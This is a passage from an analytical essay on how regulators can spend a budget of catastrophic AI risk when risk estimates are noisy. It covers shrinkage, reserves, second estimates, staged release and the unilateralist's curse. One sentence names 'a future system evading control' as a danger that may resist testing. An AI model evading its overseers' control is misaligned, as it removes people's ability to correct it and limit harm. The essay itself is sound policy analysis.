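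The replies to titotal's simulation raise the same difficulty. Jim Buhler points out that a new health programme for poor people belongs to a well-studied group, so a donor has good reason to expect it to be close to the average. A project to prevent human extinction has no such group, and it is unclear why anyone should pull its estimated value towards that of the average health programme. Daniel_Friedrich isn't sure whether a prior should raise or lower an estimate of the danger from AI. A modest forecaster might give more weight to the possibility that very advanced AI is too hard to build, but doing so requires confidence that present trends will stop.

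Analysts who can't decide between classes can average over them, as long as they average the expected risks and not the orders of magnitude. Suppose they initially think drug design is equally likely to belong with earlier software or with dangerous technologies. The estimate of 0.1 per million fits software better, so Bayes' rule lowers the probability of dangerous technologies to about 22%. The expected risk of drug design is then 0.78 × 0.04 + 0.22 × 12, or about 2.7 per million, and nearly all of it comes from the less likely class. If they had initially given dangerous technologies only a 5% probability, the expected risk would be about 0.2 per million, still twice the original estimate.

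This calculation has the same form as Ord and colleagues' formula, and a small chance of being badly wrong contributes most of the risk. It also partly answers Chris Smith. When a use looks very safe, analysts can often tell that its risk estimate should go up without knowing by how much. With a single class and the same noise and spread as in the table, the correction would lower drug design's expected risk only if the median risk in the class were below about seven in a billion, a fourteenth of the estimate.

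The direction of the correction is less certain for an estimate near the middle of the list, and its size is uncertain for every estimate. In the table, the choice of which class to compare drug design with changes its ratio about 300-fold, more than any likely improvement in the estimate could. A developer free to choose the class would tend to describe its product as software, while a critic would describe it as a dangerous technology. They could be disagreeing about the class even if they seem to be disagreeing about drug design.

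## How should a risk budget be spent when the estimates are noisy?

A decision-maker with a risk budget has to admit some uses and refuse others, even if analysts never agree on the right reference class for drug design. Noisy estimates put some of the wrong uses at the top of the list. They also make the accepted uses look safer in total than they are, so a plan whose estimated risk fits the budget can actually carry several times the budgeted risk.

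### How far the true risk exceeds the budget

Suppose a hundred uses each have a true benefit of 20 billion dollars a year and a true risk of one in a million, the same as tutoring. As in the earlier example of ten equal uses, the logarithms of the estimates are right on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for benefit and 1.5 for risk. The decision-maker accepts the 20 uses with the highest estimated benefit-to-risk ratios.

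1. The average of a lognormal quantity is e^(r²/2) times its median, which is 3.08 when r is 1.5. The estimated risks of all hundred uses therefore add up to about 308 chances per million, although the true total is 100.
2. The error in the logarithm of the ratio has a standard deviation s of 1.58. The top fifth of a bell curve starts 0.84 standard deviations above the middle.
3. Most of the 308 comes from uses with high risk estimates, which rank low. If each use counts in proportion to its estimated risk, the bell curve moves down by r²/s, or 1.42 standard deviations. The cut-off is now 2.26 standard deviations above the middle, and only 1.18% of the curve lies beyond it.
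4. The accepted uses therefore have an estimated total risk of 1.18% of 308, or 3.6 chances per million. Their true total is 20, about 5.5 times as much.

The decision-maker also expects 560 billion dollars of benefit from these uses but will get 400 billion. If the risk estimates were right on average in ordinary units, instead of on the logarithmic scale, the true risk would be 17 times the estimated total.

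The overshoot also occurs when the uses differ in merit. If the true risks varied as much as the noise, the accepted uses would be much safer than the rest, but their total true risk would still be about 5.4 times the estimated total.

The overshoot gets worse as the budget shrinks. The table gives average results for different numbers of accepted uses, with risks in chances per million.

| Uses accepted, out of 100 | Estimated total risk | True total risk | True total as a multiple of the estimate |
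|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 24 | 50 | 2.1 |
| 20 | 3.6 | 20 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 10 | 9.5 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 5 | 15 |

Going from 20 uses to 10 cuts the estimated risk by about 70% but the true risk by only half. *Estimation of Downside Risks in Project Portfolio Selection* (Kettunen and Salo, 2017) proved a similar result for companies that choose projects under a limit on financial risk. When a company tightens the limit, its real position improves, but its estimated position improves more, so a manager who relies on the estimates will think the risks are better controlled than they are.

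### What each remedy changes

A decision-maker can respond in several ways, and only some of them improve the choice of uses.

| Remedy | Does it change the order? | What does it do to the total? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank by posterior expected benefit over posterior expected risk | Yes, if some estimates are noisier than others | Corrects it if the prior is right | Needs a prior and noise levels |
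| Hold back a reserve | No | Lowers it | Cuts good uses along with bad ones |
| Rank by a pessimistic bound on risk | Yes, if some estimates are noisier than others | Lowers it, often too much or too little | Can leave much of the budget unspent |
| Get a fresh estimate of the selected uses | Only if the decision-maker ranks them again | Corrects the estimate if the errors are independent | A second analysis |
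| Pay for evidence before admitting a noisy use | Yes | Makes it more accurate | Money and delay |
| Release in stages | Yes, as evidence arrives | Limits it in the early stages | Delay, and some releases can't be staged |

A reserve is the simplest remedy, but it is easily made too small. With a budget of 3.6 chances per million, a decision-maker who knew about the 5.5-fold overshoot might accept uses only until their total estimated risk reached 0.66. That would admit seven or eight uses with a true total of about 7.6, still about twice the budget, because the smaller allowance makes the selection stricter and the underestimate worse. To keep the true total within 3.6, the decision-maker would have to stop at an estimated total of about 0.2, holding back 95% of the budget.

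Kettunen and Salo's worked example has the same problem in a milder form. A company picks 10 projects out of 40, and their estimated values add up to 125. Taking the estimates at face value, the company calculates a 5% chance that the portfolio will be worth less than 115, so a reserve of 10 seems enough for all but the worst 5% of cases. Correcting for the selection lowers that threshold to 105, so the company needs a reserve of 20.

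### Corrected expectations and pessimistic bounds

The four-use example can show how much a better ranking helps. Drug design, tutoring and software repair together fitted the budget of 6.1 chances per million on the raw estimates, but their expected risks after shrinkage were 3.8, 1.5 and 6.6, or 11.9 in total. The table compares four ways of spending the budget, with benefits in billions of dollars a year and expected risks after shrinkage.

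| Plan | Uses accepted | Benefit | Expected risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw estimates | Drug design, tutoring and software repair | 100 | 11.9 |
| Raw order with a reserve of 4.4 | Drug design, tutoring and 13% of software repair | 48 | 6.1 |
| Order after shrinkage | Tutoring and 70% of software repair | 62 | 6.1 |
| 95% upper bound on each risk | Tutoring and 67% of drug design | 33 | 4.0 |

The reserve and the corrected order both bring the expected risk down to the budget, but the corrected order produces $14 billion more in benefit. This is because the reserve keeps drug design at the top and cuts software repair, which yields more benefit per unit of expected risk than drug design does.

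The last plan replaces each risk estimate with a figure that the true risk has only a 5% chance of exceeding, judging by the noise alone. *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates* (2026) recommends something similar for choosing a series of treatments or other interventions under a limit on cost. It treats the usual practice of comparing estimated costs with the budget as an instance of the optimizer's curse, and adds a margin proportional to the uncertainty in the cost. It also describes a stricter test, which requires the average cost in the worst few percent of cases to be within the budget. That test can reject an option that rarely goes over budget but goes far over when it does.

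Adding up pessimistic bounds for several uses in a risk budget assumes that the uses are all nearly as risky as they could be, which is unlikely if the errors in their estimates are independent. The ranking also depends on the confidence level, with drug design above software repair at 95% and below it at 99%. If every estimate is equally noisy, using bounds multiplies all the risks by the same factor and doesn't change the ranking.

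The 95% bounds also fail more than 5% of the time among selected uses. In the example of a hundred equal uses, five have a true risk above their bound. Nearly all of those five are among the 20 accepted, because their risks were badly underestimated, so the bound fails for about a quarter of the accepted uses.

If a budget is defined as a total probability of catastrophe, spending it requires only the expected risk of each use. If the posterior expectations are right, adding a margin for uncertainty reduces the benefit without correcting any error. A margin can be justified because the prior and the noise levels may be wrong, or because a regulator particularly wants to avoid breaching a limit. Jackson and colleagues suggest that enforcing a risk threshold may require upper-bound estimates, while rougher estimates may be good enough for deciding which safeguards to work on first. But if a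 model leaves out some routes to harm, even an upper bound calculated from it may be below the true risk.

### A fresh estimate of the selected uses

A second team can estimate the risks of the 20 accepted uses without seeing the first team's figures. If its estimates are right on average in ordinary units, and its errors are independent of the first team's, its total will average 20 chances per million. The team will find that the plan is over budget, but not very precisely, because the standard deviation of its total is 13 if its estimates are as noisy as the first team's.

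The decision-maker can then scale back all 20 uses by the same proportion, which leaves their order unchanged. Ranking the uses again on both teams' combined estimates would make better use of the information, but the new total would need shrinkage because the second team's errors would affect the selection too.

A second team's estimate helps less when both teams make the same mistakes. In this example, the first team typically underestimates the risk of an accepted use by a factor of about seven. If half the variance in its risk errors comes from mistakes that the second team also makes, such as trusting the same safeguard, the second team will still underestimate the risk by a factor of 2.7.

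Who chooses the second team also matters. Ziosi and colleagues report that in many supposedly external AI assessments, the developer chose and paid the assessor, set the scope, and could sometimes block publication of bad results. A developer with that much control could commission several risk estimates and publish only the lowest. Proposals to prevent this include a regulator-managed list of auditors with rotating assignments, and a legal right for auditors to publish critical findings.

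### Paying for evidence before admitting a use

Further research on a use is worth most when the result could change the plan. In the plan based on shrinkage, the last units of risk go to software repair, which yields 9.1 billion dollars for each one-in-a-million unit of risk. Drug design would do better if its true risk were below 2.2 per million. Given its estimate and the prior, there is a 69% chance that its true risk is below that level.

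If a study could reveal drug design's true risk exactly, the decision-maker would admit drug design when the risk was below 2.2 and refuse it otherwise. Averaged over the possible results, this would add about 9.4 billion dollars a year for the same expected risk. A similar study of tutoring would add only about 1.9 billion, because tutoring's risk is already known fairly well and the result would probably leave the plan unchanged. Real studies are less conclusive, so these figures are upper limits on what they would add.

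Vilkkumaa, Liesiö and Salo (2014), in *Optimal strategies for selecting project portfolios using uncertain value estimates*, worked out which projects an organisation should evaluate again before deciding which to fund. They found that carefully choosing which projects to re-evaluate can yield a much more valuable portfolio for the same total spending on projects and estimates.

For AI, the evidence will mostly concern parts of a risk model. Jackson and colleagues point to uplift studies, which measure how much better people do at a dangerous task with an AI system's help. In one kind, novices attempt hacking challenges with unrestricted access to an AI model. Analysts can compare the result with the assumption in their risk model and then update the risk model. An uplift study could greatly reduce the noise in the estimated risk of drug design if the main worry is that novices will use the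 system to make a weapon, but it would help less if the main worry is theft of the AI model.

### Releasing a use in stages

A decision-maker can also gather evidence by allowing a use on a small scale. If the risk is proportional to the number of users, opening drug design to a tenth of its intended users would add an expected 0.38 chances per million. It would bring in 2 billion dollars a year but displace about 3.4 billion dollars of software repair, for a net cost of about 1.4 billion dollars a year. That seems reasonable if the trial can supply much of the evidence that would be worth 9.4 billion dollars.

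But a small release can carry much of the risk if one malicious user is enough to cause the harm. A developer can't publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, in stages because nobody can take them back once they are public.

Someone also has to track the risk budget during a staged release. *CENTRY* (2026) proposes that an organisation divide its risk budget among datasets, hardware and models, and monitor how much each one consumes with continually updated Bayesian estimates. The same method could be applied to AI uses by starting each use at its posterior expected risk and revising that figure as evidence came in. The revision should include evidence from every stage, because uses that had a lucky run will seem safer than they are if an evaluator looks only at the latest stage.

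The data for this are patchy. According to Ziosi and colleagues, developers disclose little about where and how people use their models, and the main incident databases depend on voluntary reports.

### Why catastrophes give almost no feedback

Kettunen and Salo recommend that organisations correct their risk estimates by studying their past selections. Meta can do something like this because it repeats experiments and sees the results, but someone who spends a budget of catastrophic risk can't learn from past selections this way.

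In the example with a hundred uses, the decision-maker thinks the 20 accepted uses carry a total risk of 3.6 in a million per year, but the true risk is 20 in a million. The chance of a catastrophe over ten years is therefore 0.02% rather than 0.004%, and the average wait for one is 50,000 years. At either rate, the decade will almost certainly pass without a catastrophe, so the decision-maker will see no sign of the error.

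A long safe record can make a method look reliable when the method has hardly been tested. For example, if annual risks of 20 per million and 3.6 per million seemed equally likely at the start, ten safe years would reduce the probability of the higher figure only from 50% to about 49.996%.

Safeguard failures happen more often than catastrophes and could give faster feedback. But turning a count of them into a probability of catastrophe requires another estimate, and Jackson and colleagues note that near misses are poorly documented. Kettunen and Salo would simulate the selection where no past record exists. A simulation requires a distribution of true risks and a noise level, so it relies on the same judgements as a prior.

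### Does shrinkage penalise new uses?

Shrinkage moved drug design from first place to third because its estimate was noisy, not because anyone had found a danger. A developer could fairly object that this favours familiar uses and that society will lose real benefits. In the example, the corrected ranking leaves drug design out of the plan even though there is a 69% chance that it deserves a place. If its true risk is the original estimate of 0.1 per million, leaving it out costs about 19 billion dollars a year, after subtracting the benefit of the small amount of software repair it would displace.

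The decision is still right on average, given the prior, because the expected risk of 3.8 per million includes the other 31% of cases, in which the risk may be far higher. A thorough study could also remove the penalty. If it reduced the noise in drug design's estimate from a factor of 10 to a factor of 2 and the estimate stayed at 0.1 per million, the expected risk would fall to about 0.18 per million and drug design would return to the top of the list.

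This reply depends on there being opportunities to gather evidence. A use that the decision-maker refuses outright produces no operating data, so a mistaken refusal can last indefinitely. Small trials and published standards for what counts as enough evidence would help. For some dangers, such as a future system evading control, there may be no practical test that is convincing, and then the penalty remains. The loss falls on people who would have benefited from the use, so it deserves as much attention as the risk, but it doesn't justify accepting a low risk estimate at face value.

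### When several developers choose separately

The calculations so far assume a single decision-maker. Selection becomes stronger if any one of several developers can expose everyone to the risk by starting the same use, for instance by publishing a dangerous method. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). It arises even if all the developers are well-meaning and unbiased.

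In their model, each agent's estimate of an initiative equals its true value plus independent noise, and each agent goes ahead if its estimate is above zero. If F is the probability that one agent correctly decides against a harmful initiative, the probability that at least one of N agents goes ahead is 1 − F^N. Suppose the true value is one standard deviation of the noise below zero. A single agent then goes ahead 16% of the time, and at least one of four agents does so about 50% of the time.

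The same thing can happen with benefit-to-risk ratios. In the four-use example, automated AI research has a true ratio of 2, and a use needs a ratio of at least 12 to enter the plan. With the noise levels from the hundred-use example, one developer would estimate its ratio at above 12 about 13% of the time. If five developers made independent estimates, at least one would do so about half the time. The chance is lower if the developers share data and therefore make similar errors.

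Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. The agents can pool their information, though this may be impractical, or dangerous if the information is hazardous. They can also vote. In the example with five developers, a majority would wrongly approve automated AI research less than 2% of the time. Each agent can also apply a stricter threshold on its own, by asking how good the initiative would be if everyone else had judged it not worth doing. When true values average zero and vary as much as the noise, the best threshold rises from zero for one agent to 0.54 standard deviations for two and 1 for four.

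A shared risk budget would also have to cover all developers. If five developers each spend a separate budget of 3.6 chances per million in the way described earlier, the true total risk is about 100 chances per million.

Giving several bodies a veto creates the opposite problem, because the most pessimistic estimate then determines the outcome. Tutoring has a true ratio of 20, and a single regulator with the same noise would estimate it at above 12 about 63% of the time. Three independent regulators would all do so only 25% of the time.

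*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that unilateral action has often been beneficial, and cites Bostrom and colleagues' admission that history does not clearly support their principle. One example Bostrom and colleagues give is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War when most colleagues with access would probably have opposed it. They reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have discouraged independent action too much for other reasons. They can also point to a clear failure in Australia, where one landowner released a dozen or two rabbits in 1859, expecting little harm, and the descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. The objection is stronger for leaks and inventions, whose harms are usually limited, than for AI uses chosen under a budget for catastrophic risk.

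### Many descriptions of one use

A single developer can produce a similar effect by describing one use in several ways. A tutoring system could be described as homework help, language practice, exam preparation or a general assistant for students. Each description suggests different comparisons, numbers of users and ways of causing harm, so the estimates may differ even though the system and its users are the same.

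If a developer tries ten descriptions with independent errors and submits the one with the highest ratio, shrinkage removes only part of the error, as with the best of ten analyses. With the same noise as before, the submitted ratio will typically be 11 times the true ratio before shrinkage. If the logarithms of true ratios vary between uses with a standard deviation of 1, shrinkage will reduce this to about twice the true ratio. In practice, the errors would probably be correlated because the descriptions concern the same system, which would make the exaggeration smaller.

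A regulator can prevent most of this by fixing the description before anyone estimates the risk, or by asking for every version and averaging their estimates. The description also has to match what the developer can enforce. "Tutoring without advanced chemistry" should get a lower risk estimate only if students can't actually get help with advanced chemistry.

### Would the rules of 2026 supply a second estimate?

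Illinois passed a law in 2026 that requires yearly independent audits of large frontier AI developers starting in 2028. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that this requirement goes further than the otherwise similar laws in California and New York.

Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, which includes following its own safety framework. The report must also describe any material deviations, assess the company's internal controls, and explain the audit's methods and conflicts of interest. The auditor does not have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe, so the audits would not provide a second estimate of risk. A developer could pass with a risk estimate ten times too low if it had followed its published procedures.

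The law requires a developer to describe in its framework its approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and to summarise in its report on each new model how far they were involved. But the law sets no minimum for that involvement. These assessments also concern a whole model, not its separate uses, so they would not supply the figures for a ranking.

Some of the law's other provisions could still be useful. Auditors can see unredacted documents, so they could check whether a developer made several estimates and published the best one, if their remit allows it. They can't have a financial interest in the developer or be paid according to the result, but the developer still chooses and pays them. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and from 2029 the state will publish yearly summaries. These reports could provide some of the feedback that catastrophes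 can't, but most kinds of incident count only if they have caused injury or death, so many near misses will go unreported.

Europe's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to providing a second estimate, because it requires independent external assessments under certain conditions, according to Ziosi and colleagues. These assessments usually cover a system's performance or a particular danger, such as biological weapons, and there is little agreement on how deep they should go.

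*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) outlines a system in which developers model the risks of their products, independent experts audit the models, and regulators compare the results with limits set in advance. The regulator would still be relying on the developer's estimates. To correct for selection, the auditors would also have to produce their own estimates without seeing the developer's, and the regulator would need a record of the uses and estimates that the developer left out.
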